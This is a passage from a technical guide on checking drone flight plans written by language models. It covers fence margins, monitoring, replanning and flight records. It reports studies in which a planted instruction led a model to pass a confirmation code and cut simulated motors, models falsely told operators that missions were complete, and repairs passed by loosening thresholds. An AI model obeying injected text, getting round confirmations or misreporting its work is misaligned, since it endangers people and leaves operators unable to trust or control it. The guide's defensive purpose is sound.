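|---|---|
| Tracking error | 3 m |
| Position error | 2 m |
| Reaction, 1 s at 5 m/s | 5 m |
| Braking, 5² / (2 × 2) | 6.25 m |
| **Total** | **16.25 m** |

A waypoint must lie at least 16.25 m inside the fence, so the model may move a point on the edge of the grid up to 13.75 m outward. The monitor's threshold is 13.25 m inside the fence, 3 m beyond the outermost permitted waypoint, so that ordinary tracking error doesn't trigger the monitor. If the drone crosses the threshold at full speed, it still stops inside the fence, even if the position estimate is wrong by 2 m in the worst direction.

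The fence is a square, so the software only has to check the waypoints, because a straight leg between two permitted points stays inside the square. With an L-shaped fence or a forbidden circle around a mast, a leg can leave the permitted area even when both its endpoints are permitted, so the software has to check the legs too.

Speed makes a large difference, because the braking distance grows with its square:

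| Speed | Reaction and braking | Distance inside the fence | Room to move outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 5.25 m | 10.25 m | 19.75 m |
| 5 m/s | 11.25 m | 16.25 m | 13.75 m |
| 6 m/s | 15 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 8 m/s | 24 m | 29 m | 1 m |

At 9 m/s even the original grid would be too close to the fence. The limit on waypoints therefore depends on the speed limit, and a model that may raise the speed in flight has to use the smaller area allowed at the higher speed. A slower monitor also reduces the allowed area. With a reaction time of 2 s instead of 1 s, a drone flying at 5 m/s travels another 5 m before it brakes, and the waypoint may move only 8.75 m.

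The battery sets a separate limit. The roof survey has 120 s to spare, and the model can spend them on hovering, on extra distance or on both:

extra hovering time + extra distance / (5 m/s) ≤ 120 s.

A 60 s hold above the skylight uses half of the spare flight time and leaves 60 s, enough for 300 m of extra path. Moving the point at the start of the second row outward by the full 13.75 m adds only about 15 m to the path, or 3 s, so the fence limits that change long before the battery does. The old 600 s battery leaves only 30 s to spare, so with it the software should refuse the 60 s hold.

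The software has to keep a running total of holds and delays. Two holds of 60 s use up the whole allowance, and a third of the same length would break the requirement. The software should also measure each waypoint's movement from the tested position. If the rule were "at most 10 m from the current position", two changes could move a waypoint 20 m and put it only 10 m from the fence.

### A tracking error that holds for any path

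The least certain number in the fence calculation is the 3 m of tracking error, which the drone may exceed on a new plan with sharper turns. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a bound on tracking error that holds for any path within a given speed limit.

They use two models of the same aircraft. The *planning model* is a point that can move in any direction at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The *tracking model* is a quadcopter with ten variables, including its tilt and its speed, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. Before the flight, a computer works out a chase between them. The quadcopter tries to catch the point, while the point and the wind do everything they can to get away. If r is the quadcopter's state relative to the point and ℓ(r) its distance from it, the computer looks for

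V(r) = the largest ℓ that ever occurs, if both sides play as well as possible from r.

The smallest value of V gives the *tracking error bound*. If the quadcopter starts close enough to the point and follows the strategy from the chase, it never gets farther from the point than this bound. A real planner doesn't move the point to evade the quadcopter, so it can only make tracking easier. The computation uses only the difference between the two models, not the route or the obstacles, so the bound also holds for routes planned later.

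In flight, the software enlarges every obstacle by the bound, and the planner finds a path around the enlarged obstacles. Herbert and colleagues allow any planner, including a neural network, so a language model could serve as the planner. Something still has to convert the model's waypoints into a path that respects the speed limit and check that path against the obstacles.

For their quadcopter, the bound was 0.81 m in each direction. In a fuller treatment, *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) let the aircraft tilt further and got a bound of about 0.9 m. Most of the computation was done beforehand and took about 12 hours on a laptop, while the controller needed about 5 ms per step in flight. In a simulated flight past three obstacles that the quadcopter detected on the way, the error stayed below 0.9 m with the wind always blowing in the worst direction.

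This number doesn't apply to the roof survey, which flies ten times as fast, in wind up to 80 times as strong, and needs its own computation. For some combinations of aircraft and planner, no constant bound exists because the planning model can keep pulling away from the aircraft. For one such combination, Chen and colleagues computed a bound that grows with time, so it is only useful for a limited period. Near the edge of the bound, the guarantee also requires a special controller that an ordinary autopilot doesn't have. The drone must also detect obstacles from a distance of at least twice the bound plus one planning step, or about 1.7 m in the 2017 example, and the obstacles must be stationary.

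Many operators will still have to measure the tracking error in test flights. The chase suggests testing the sharpest turns and reversals that the limits allow, at the highest speed and in the strongest wind. The largest error from these flights is a much better basis for a limit than the error from a normal survey, though it doesn't prove that larger errors are impossible.

### Keeping some speed in reserve

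If a plan already uses a drone's full speed, the replanner can only make up a delay by dropping part of the job. Silano, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems*, avoid this when they plan the inspection of a wind turbine with three drones. The first plan limits each drone to a speed of 0.7 or 1 m/s and an acceleration of 0.7 or 1 m/s². If a gust or a fault puts a drone more than 1 m from where it should be, the software replans its path to the next task with limits of 2 m/s and 5 m/s², which apply until the drone is back on schedule. The other drones keep their original plans. The first plan took about two and a half minutes to compute, but replanning one drone's remaining tasks takes far less computation.

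For the roof survey, the operator could plan at 5 m/s and allow up to 6 m/s after a delay. After the seventh hover, 640 m of flying remain. Flying this distance at 6 m/s takes 107 s instead of 128 s, so the drone can make up 21 s. The tester has to simulate the faster flight as well and use the fence limits for 6 m/s from the start. Otherwise the model could move a waypoint 13.75 m outward and then fly towards it at 6 m/s, when only a 10 m move is safe at that speed.

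Flying faster to make up time doesn't necessarily save charge, because it can draw more power. A drone delayed by a headwind may have less charge left if it speeds up. The reserve of speed helps most when the flight has a deadline, and the operator should keep a separate reserve of charge.

### DroneServer

Ramos Silva and Burke ran the most extensive test of limits on a language model that commands drones. They treat the model as an untrustworthy commander and put all the safety checks in DroneServer, a program between the model and the aircraft. A second program passes the operator's request to the model and carries out the model's tool calls until the model signals that the mission is finished. The 98 tools cover takeoff, movement, missions and telemetry, and DroneServer translates the tool calls into MAVLink for ArduPilot or PX4.

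Before any command reaches the aircraft, the server checks the following, in this order:

1. whether the client may issue this command
2. the state of the aircraft
3. how dangerous the command is
4. whether the client is sending commands too often
5. the confirmation code, if the command is a destructive one such as cutting the motors
6. the bounds on altitude, speed and coordinates
7. the geofence
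8. any other preconditions

When DroneServer refuses a command, it sends the model an explanation of which rule the command broke and how to fix it. PEACE instead changes a forbidden altitude to the nearest permitted one automatically. If one of the checks crashes, DroneServer blocks the command. An emergency landing or return needs no code and doesn't count towards the frequency limit. When the telemetry is out of date, the server refuses commands that would start a movement but still lets the aircraft recover. The checks add a median of 0.12 ms to each call.

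The confirmation code is the weak point: a confirmation that passes through the model is not an independent check on the model.

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, each with one model flying one mission. In 863 of them, eleven models flew eight missions in simulation, about half on ArduPilot and half on PX4. Another 147 simulated trials covered further models and two harder missions. The remaining 27 used small real quadcopters in netted cages, and 25 of those passed. On six routine missions, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. If a pass also required hovering for the right length of time, only one model reached 90% on ArduPilot and three did on PX4. The pass rates are probably a little high, because the team repeated some failed trials after fixing server faults and counted the new results.

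In the 110 fence trials, the request was to fly to a point 50 km away. The models declined 48 times, and the server blocked the other 62 attempts. The team also ran the mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server from which DroneServer developed, which has no fence. There the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. Operators evidently cannot count on models to decline such requests, and the fence accounts for the difference between the two servers.

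Still, a target 50 km away is about the easiest case for a fence. The check is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, so 62 refusals of the same request are little more evidence than one. They don't show what happens with a target 1 m outside the fence, or with a leg that leaves the fence between two permitted points. The team's own set of 29 attacks and misuses adds some variety, and the server behaved as intended in all of them. On a real aircraft in flight, the server also refused a script's command to fly 30 m beyond the fence, and the aircraft held its position and then landed normally. The fence is only two-dimensional, with a separate altitude limit, and it doesn't apply to commands from another ground station connected directly to the aircraft.

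DroneServer also does less than F3269 specifies. It mostly refuses commands, whereas a full run-time assurance system takes over and brings the aircraft back. If a gust pushes the drone towards the fence, there is no command to refuse, so the autopilot's own fence has to act. For long flights, the server can hold the whole mission and monitor it, but it checks the aircraft only about every two seconds. In this mode, the flight doesn't depend on the connection. A 37.8-minute survey finished even though the script that started it was disconnected for four minutes. An operator can also use this mode to change the plan in flight, and the server keeps flying the old plan until a complete new one has passed the checks.

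No trial included an in-flight change of plan, so the results don't show how often a model would find a useful change that stays within the limits.

European regulators are heading towards a similar division of labour. According to Ramos Silva and Burke's summary of a June 2026 draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a large general-purpose model would count as an off-the-shelf component and could not contribute to anything worse than a slight loss of safety. Any stronger safety claim would have to rest on the monitor and on a way to stop the aircraft that doesn't involve the model.

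### When the airspace approval is tighter than the fence

The operator doesn't always choose the limits alone. In *U-space*, the European Union's system for drone traffic in designated airspace, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664 requires an authorisation for each flight. The operator submits the intended path in space and time, and the authorisation sets how far the drone may deviate from it. An operator who can't stay within those thresholds has to request a new authorisation. Under ASTM F3548, a standard for the services that coordinate drone flights, each flight similarly reserves one or more volumes of airspace for a period of time, and the services compare these with the volumes of other flights. A drone that leaves its volume becomes "nonconforming". If it can't get back, it becomes "contingent", which warns the other operators.

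An approved volume therefore acts as a second fence, with an expiry time. Suppose the volume for the roof survey extends only 20 m beyond the grid and expires 480 s after takeoff. With the same 16.25 m allowance for errors and stopping, a waypoint may move only 3.75 m outward. The survey takes 420 s, so one 60 s hold uses all the remaining time, although the battery would allow 120 s of holding. The software that checks changes needs both the fence and the approved volume, and must apply whichever is tighter at each point.

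If the closer look at the skylight doesn't fit, the drone has to continue with the old plan or wait inside its volume until a new approval arrives, and waiting uses up charge. The operator can request a larger volume or a longer period before the flight, but a larger volume is more likely to conflict with somebody else's. The route home also has to lie inside the volume, because a backup route through another drone's airspace isn't safe.

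### Inside every limit and still wrong

After the closer look at the skylight, the model might skip the last row to save charge, or return to the wrong point and photograph part of the roof twice. Limits on space and charge would not prevent either mistake. No aircraft left its permitted zone in DroneServer's trials, yet 124 of the 1,037 trials failed.

The operator can add rules about the job itself. For the roof survey, one rule could require the drone to hover for at least 10 s at each of the sixteen points before it lands, unless a person has agreed to skip one. Software can check a new list of waypoints against this rule before accepting it, just as it checks the list against the fence. The rule has to account for the points already visited, so that the new plan doesn't repeat them or leave out any that remain.

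Rules about order are harder to write. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plan a drone's route through the rooms of a building, with conditions such as "don't visit the black room before the orange room". GPT-4's plan visited the black room first, which a geofence around the building would not have prevented. Their system has a language model translate the request into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. It collects 200 formulas from 20 paraphrases of the request, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the largest group. As the model writes the plan, the system blocks any step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. On drone tasks, this raised the share of plans that met the user's conditions by 10.8% over the best earlier planner.

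The vote helps against occasional translation mistakes, but not against a misunderstanding that most of the paraphrases share. For a job known in advance, such as the roof survey, the operator can avoid the translation by writing the rules by hand on Tuesday and testing them on plans with deliberate faults: one with a missing point, one with a repeated row and one that lands too early. A new request in flight may still need a rule that nobody wrote. For example, the rule about sixteen hovers doesn't check whether the drone went to the right dark patch.

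## Checking a changed plan in the air and comparing the flight with the evidence

At the end of the seventh hover, 182 s into the roof survey, the operator asks for a closer look at the dark patch near the skylight, and the language model returns a new plan for the rest of the flight. Software outside the model then has to decide whether the drone may fly it:

1. **Keep the drone safe during the check.** If the validated plan is still safe, the drone continues with it. If something like a new crane is in the way, the drone holds its position.
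2. **Compare the two plans.** The software converts both to the standard form, leaves out the points already visited, and lists what the new plan adds, moves or drops. If nothing differs, no further check is needed.
3. **Check the limits** on space, speed, altitude and energy, and the rules about the job, such as the sixteen hovers.
4. **Simulate the rest of the flight** from the drone's present state, if there is time.
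5. **Accept the change, ask the operator, or reject it.** After a rejection, the drone continues with the old plan, or returns if the old plan is no longer safe.

### The present state and the switch

The checks have to start from the drone's measured position and charge, which may differ from what the plan assumed. Suppose a headwind has made the drone use as much charge as 230 s of flying in still air, instead of the planned 182 s. By the original figures, the survey with the closer look takes 460 s, within the 540 s allowed. But the drone is using charge 26% faster than planned, and only 310 s worth of its allowance remains. At this rate, the rest of the old plan needs 301 s worth and still passes, but adding the closer look raises that to 351 s, so the software has to reject the change.

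The check also has to cover the switch from the old plan to the new one. The drone surveys the pad from 20 m above it, well over the 10 m mast, but a closer look might take it down to 8 m. The way down may be clear from the eighth point but blocked by the mast from the seventh. If the software checks the new plan from the eighth point and the drone starts it from the seventh, the drone could hit the mast even though both plans passed.

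The software can prevent this by choosing the switching point in advance. If the drone will switch after its hover at the eighth point, the check can take 22 s (12 s of flying and 10 s of hovering) without delaying the survey. If the check isn't finished by then, the drone continues with the old plan and the software can try again for the ninth point. The onboard planner in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026) sets its time limit in a similar way. Its search for a route lasts as long as the aircraft takes to reach the next waypoint. In one test case, the planner worked out a diversion after a storm warning arrived 300 s into the flight.

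The gatekeeper method attaches a backup path home to every new path. It also covers the switch to a new path because, as *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) explains, the software builds each candidate path from the latest information. The drone still has a safe path if a check is late. In the version that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* describes, the time for which the drone may follow a new path counts down between checks, and the drone flies its backup if that time runs out.

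### How long the check can take

The roof survey has 120 spare seconds. The closer look takes 40 of them, and the operator may want to keep 30 for delays, which would leave 50 for hovering while the software checks the plan.

Fifty seconds is too short for most full validations. When Astu and colleagues used AeroEval with o3-mini, the median time for one cycle of writing and checking a program was 49 to 585 s, depending on the mission and excluding simulation. The shortest would leave 1 s for simulation, and the longest is longer than the whole survey. With simulation and all corrections included, runs that ended with an accepted program took from about 115 s to 2.4 hours. The code check took at most 30% of the time and the flight-path check at most 25%. Most of the rest was spent writing programs and simulating flights.

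An operator who only needs to simulate one new list of waypoints can do better. The remaining flight, including the closer look, takes 278 s. If the model takes 3 s to reply, 47 s of the 50 s are left, so the simulator must run at about six times real time. If the drone flies on to the eighth point during the check instead, 19 s are left to simulate the final 256 s, and the simulator must run at about fourteen times real time. The operator should measure before the flight whether the computer at the site can reach these speeds.

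The software needs a deadline after which it rejects a change to the plan, because a typical running time doesn't rule out slow calls. In *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026), the median call to a conventional replanner took less than a second, but a few took much longer.

### Faster checks

| Check | Time | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
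| **Geometry and arithmetic** | Milliseconds | A leg outside the fence, too little battery | Overshoot in turns, commands that the autopilot skips |
| **Preview with a simple motion model** | Usually under a second | Wrong order, bad timing, missed points | Errors in the flight code, most effects of wind |
| **Full simulation at 14 times normal speed** | 18 s for the final 256 s | How the flight code carries out the plan | Anything missing from the simulated site |
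| **Text-based simulation** | At least two model calls | A wrong direction or a missing step | Wind, battery and obstacles |

The geometric checks should come first because they are quick and can reject a plan before anyone spends time simulating it. Uysal and colleagues point out that a tester can also verify such checks separately from the language model.

In *AURORA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns a written request into a simulation of road traffic and a drone, then repairs the scenario if it misses a requirement. They measured a typical repair at 194 to 249 s, depending on the model. Most of that time went on rerunning the simulator, and little on finding the fault and proposing a correction. They therefore test corrections in a simple motion model before returning to the full simulator.

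A simple simulation can also be fast enough to compare several versions of a change. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, the software simulates the proposed path and varies only when the vehicle switches to its backup. In a simulated formation flight, this produced nearly optimal paths in 1% of the time a general optimizer needed.

In *text-based simulation*, a language model reads the program and describes in words where the drone would go. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) then uses a second model to compare the description with the task. The tests used 20 tasks of 6 to 19 actions each. When the programs were correct, 97.5% of the descriptions were accurate with o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini. Judgments of whether a program did its task were less accurate,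 averaging 91.7%. For programs with a deliberate error, the accuracy of these judgments was 90.0% with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini, so roughly one in ten faulty programs either passed or got a wrong explanation.

The method tracks only position and heading, so it could detect that a plan would send the drone south instead of north, but not that the drone will run out of charge or hit the mast. Wang and colleagues argue that the method avoids long simulator runs, for example when a task includes watching an area for 15 minutes, but they give no running times. Since the check needs at least one model call for the description and another for the verdict, it may not be faster than a sped-up simulator.

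For the roof survey, text-based simulation adds little. If the new plan is a list of waypoints, ordinary code can read the positions. If the plan is a program, the software can run it with a dummy drone that only records commands, which gives exact positions for the branches that run. Text-based simulation is more useful before the flight, when nobody has set up a simulator for an unusual robot and a person will review the result.

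### When to ask the operator

If the simulation doesn't finish in time, the software can still accept a change that passes the geometric checks, provided the operator tested the limits themselves. Otherwise it should ask the operator, giving the differences and the margins, for example "adds 100 m and 20 s of hovering, goes down to 8 m, passes 6 m from the mast, leaves 80 s of battery time". If the operator doesn't answer before the switching point, the drone continues with the old plan if that is still safe.

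An operator's confirmation of a command must not pass through the language model. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction in the text that the models read, telling them to cut the motors. DroneServer replied to the command with a request for confirmation and a one-time code. Grok 4.20, with reasoning switched off, returned the code in all ten of its trials and cut the motors of the simulated aircraft, which was on the ground each time. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built one.

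### Checking the assumptions during the flight

Even an accepted plan depends on assumptions about the wind, the battery and how closely the drone follows its path. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking such assumptions while a machine is running. The method starts from a mathematical model of the machine and its controller, and a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state. The proof covers the real machine only while it behaves like the model, so the method derives run-time checks from the model, and the machine switches to a safe fallback when a check fails.

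Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds at most m litres, the model allows

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. After t seconds, the level should be x + f·t. Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 5 litres and the controller sets an inflow of 0.4 litres per second. One second later the sensor should read 5.4 litres, give or take a small allowance for measurement error, but it reads 5.6. The tank is nowhere near overflowing, but more water is coming in than the model predicts, so the proof no longer applies to this tank.

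ModelPlex uses three kinds of check:

- A *model monitor* compares each measurement with the previous one and tests whether the model could have produced the change.
- A *controller monitor* tests each command before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one with a command that is known to be safe.
- A *prediction monitor* tests whether a command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check, if the machine deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

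A monitor that checks only whether the tank has overflowed would detect the problem too late. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends the method to inexact sensors and actuators, Mitsch and Platzer explain that stopping with an error, as a program can, doesn't undo what a physical machine has already done. Software can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors, but once the machine itself has deviated from the model, the fallback has to start early enough to prevent damage. The guarantee also requires a limit on how far the real machine can deviate. If a monitor's checks fail often, the model is probably inadequate and needs revising.

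The operator of the roof survey has simulations instead of a proof, so staying within the tested ranges doesn't guarantee safety. But the operator can compare the flight with what the simulations assumed and predicted. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring for a spacecraft. A computer model predicts the spacecraft's state, and each subsystem has its own threshold that the difference between prediction and telemetry must stay below. Separate thresholds are useful for a drone too, because a bad reading may affect only part of the evidence.

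| Reading during the roof survey | Evidence it withdraws | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Wind** above the tested 8 m/s | Path and battery results for the rest of the flight | Return if the tested return covers this wind, otherwise land at a safe spot |
| **Tracking error** above the 3 m used for the fence limits | Fence limits, until the software recalculates them | Cancel changes that no longer fit |
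| **Energy use** too high to finish with the reserve | Battery result | Drop the closer look or the last row, or return |
| **Position error** possibly above 2 m | Fence and clearance results, and the tracking error reading | Stop accepting changes, and land if the position doesn't recover |

Suppose the drone strays 4 m from its path. By the fence calculation for 5 m/s, waypoints must then be at least 17.25 m inside the fence instead of 16.25 m. The original grid is 30 m inside, so its fence result still holds by the margin argument. A new waypoint that the software accepted at 16.5 m is now too close to the fence, and the drone must not fly to it.

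The battery threshold can also be calculated in advance. The original survey takes 420 s and may use 540 s, so energy use can be up to 28% above the simulated rate. Adding the closer look increases the time to 460 s and reduces the margin to 17%. The software therefore needs to recalculate the threshold whenever it accepts a change. It should compare energy use with the simulation at every waypoint, because a warning when the battery falls to a quarter is too late for a drone that still has to fly home.

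### What to record

After the flight, someone should be able to work out which plan the drone was following at any moment, and why. The record needs:

- the frozen mission with its hash, and the simulation evidence for it
- every proposed change, including rejected ones, with its cause, the prompt and the model's reply
- the drone's position, charge and active waypoint at the time of each proposal
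- the result of every check, with its margins and the time it took
- the decision, who or what made it, and the moment of the switch
- the telemetry, the commands sent to the autopilot, and any reading that left its tested range

All entries should use the same clock. Otherwise, an operator may not be able to tell whether the drone left its path before or after the plan changed.

The record should also keep changes to the plan separate from changes to the requirements. In AURORA, some repairs made a scenario pass by relaxing the threshold instead of correcting the behavior. Wu and colleagues use the repair logs to distinguish these two kinds of repair. If someone shortens the required hover from 10 s to 8 s during the roof survey, the record should show that the drone met a weaker requirement.

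### Success according to the flight data

A language model's closing message is poor evidence that a mission succeeded. In half of the failed flights that Ramos Silva and Burke recorded (62 of 124), the model sent the operator a message that the mission was complete.

They read all 62 transcripts. In five, the model repeated a false status from their server. In 23, it misread a true message, most often the "success" the server returned when it accepted a movement command. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the claim. One model wrote that its mission was complete alongside its position, which was 1,209 m from the launch point.

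Ramos Silva and Burke found these errors because they judged each flight from records that the model couldn't change: telemetry from a separate recorder, the server's command log, and the recorded messages to and from the autopilot. They conclude that a mission's status must come from the part of the system that tracks it. The five false statuses show that even that part can be wrong, so each flight should be judged from its recorded data. For the roof survey, software can check the telemetry for sixteen hovers of at least 10 s at the right points, the smallest distance to the fence, and the charge at landing, but the photographs need a separate check.

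A flight can also finish without an error and still miss a requirement. When Wu and colleagues ran the simulations with AURORA's fixed program but without its checks and repairs, every scenario ran to the end, yet between 34% and 58%, depending on the model, missed at least one requirement.

The drone's own position estimate can also be wrong. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes a simulated flight without satellite navigation in which the aircraft landed and switched off its motors. Its navigation system put it 6.42 m from the destination, but it was 31.62 m away, beyond the 25 m limit. The simulator supplied the true position, but after a real flight the operator needs an independent measurement, such as landmarks in the photographs or the landing spot measured on the ground.

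### Changed plan, changed conditions or simulator error

A real flight will rarely match its simulation exactly. The operator can find out why by repeating the simulation, first with the plan that the drone actually flew and then with the recorded conditions as well. Suppose the roof survey took 505 s instead of 420 s:

| Simulation or flight | Duration | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's simulation | 420 s | | |
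| Simulation with the closer look | 460 s | 40 s | Changed plan |
| Simulation with the closer look and the recorded wind | 485 s | 25 s | Changed conditions |
| Actual flight | 505 s | 20 s | Simulator error, or a fault in the aircraft |

If the plan changed in flight to allow a closer look and stayed within the tested limits, the operator doesn't have to test the limits again. It may still be worth simulating and freezing the new plan if clients are likely to ask for it again. If a forbidden change got through, the operator should stop accepting changes in flight until someone has corrected and retested the software that enforces the limits.

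The operator doesn't need a new test if the wind stayed within the tested range. If the wind was stronger, a safe landing shows only that one flight went well. Before flying in such wind again, the operator should simulate the flight in those conditions, including the return from different points.

The last 20 s of delay could come from an error in the simulator or a fault in the aircraft, such as a worn motor. To find out which, the operator can fly the same plan with a second drone. If the second drone is just as slow, the simulator is probably wrong, which matters for every mission tested with it. An error of 20 s in 485 s is about 4%, which would add about 17 s to the original survey. With the 720 s battery, the spare time would fall from 120 s to 103 s, which is still ample. With the 600 s battery, it would fall from 30 s to 13 s, and the operator may want to stop using that battery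 for the full survey until further flights have shown how large the error can get.

The simulator may also misrepresent the drone's computers and communication links. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *C2Flight*, point out that these parts affect the whole control loop, so it is hard to predict how well the drone will fly from measurements of each part. If the error comes from these parts, subtracting a few seconds from the margin may not be enough. The operator should then correct the simulator and repeat the tests of every mission that depended on it.

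The software that carries out the plan can also be at fault. Thirteen of the failures that Ramos Silva and Burke recorded on PX4 came from their server, which accepted the plan and reported that the mission had started but didn't fly it. In 11 of the 13, the model's plan was correct, so regenerating it would not have helped. The operator should therefore find out which part failed before asking the model for another plan.
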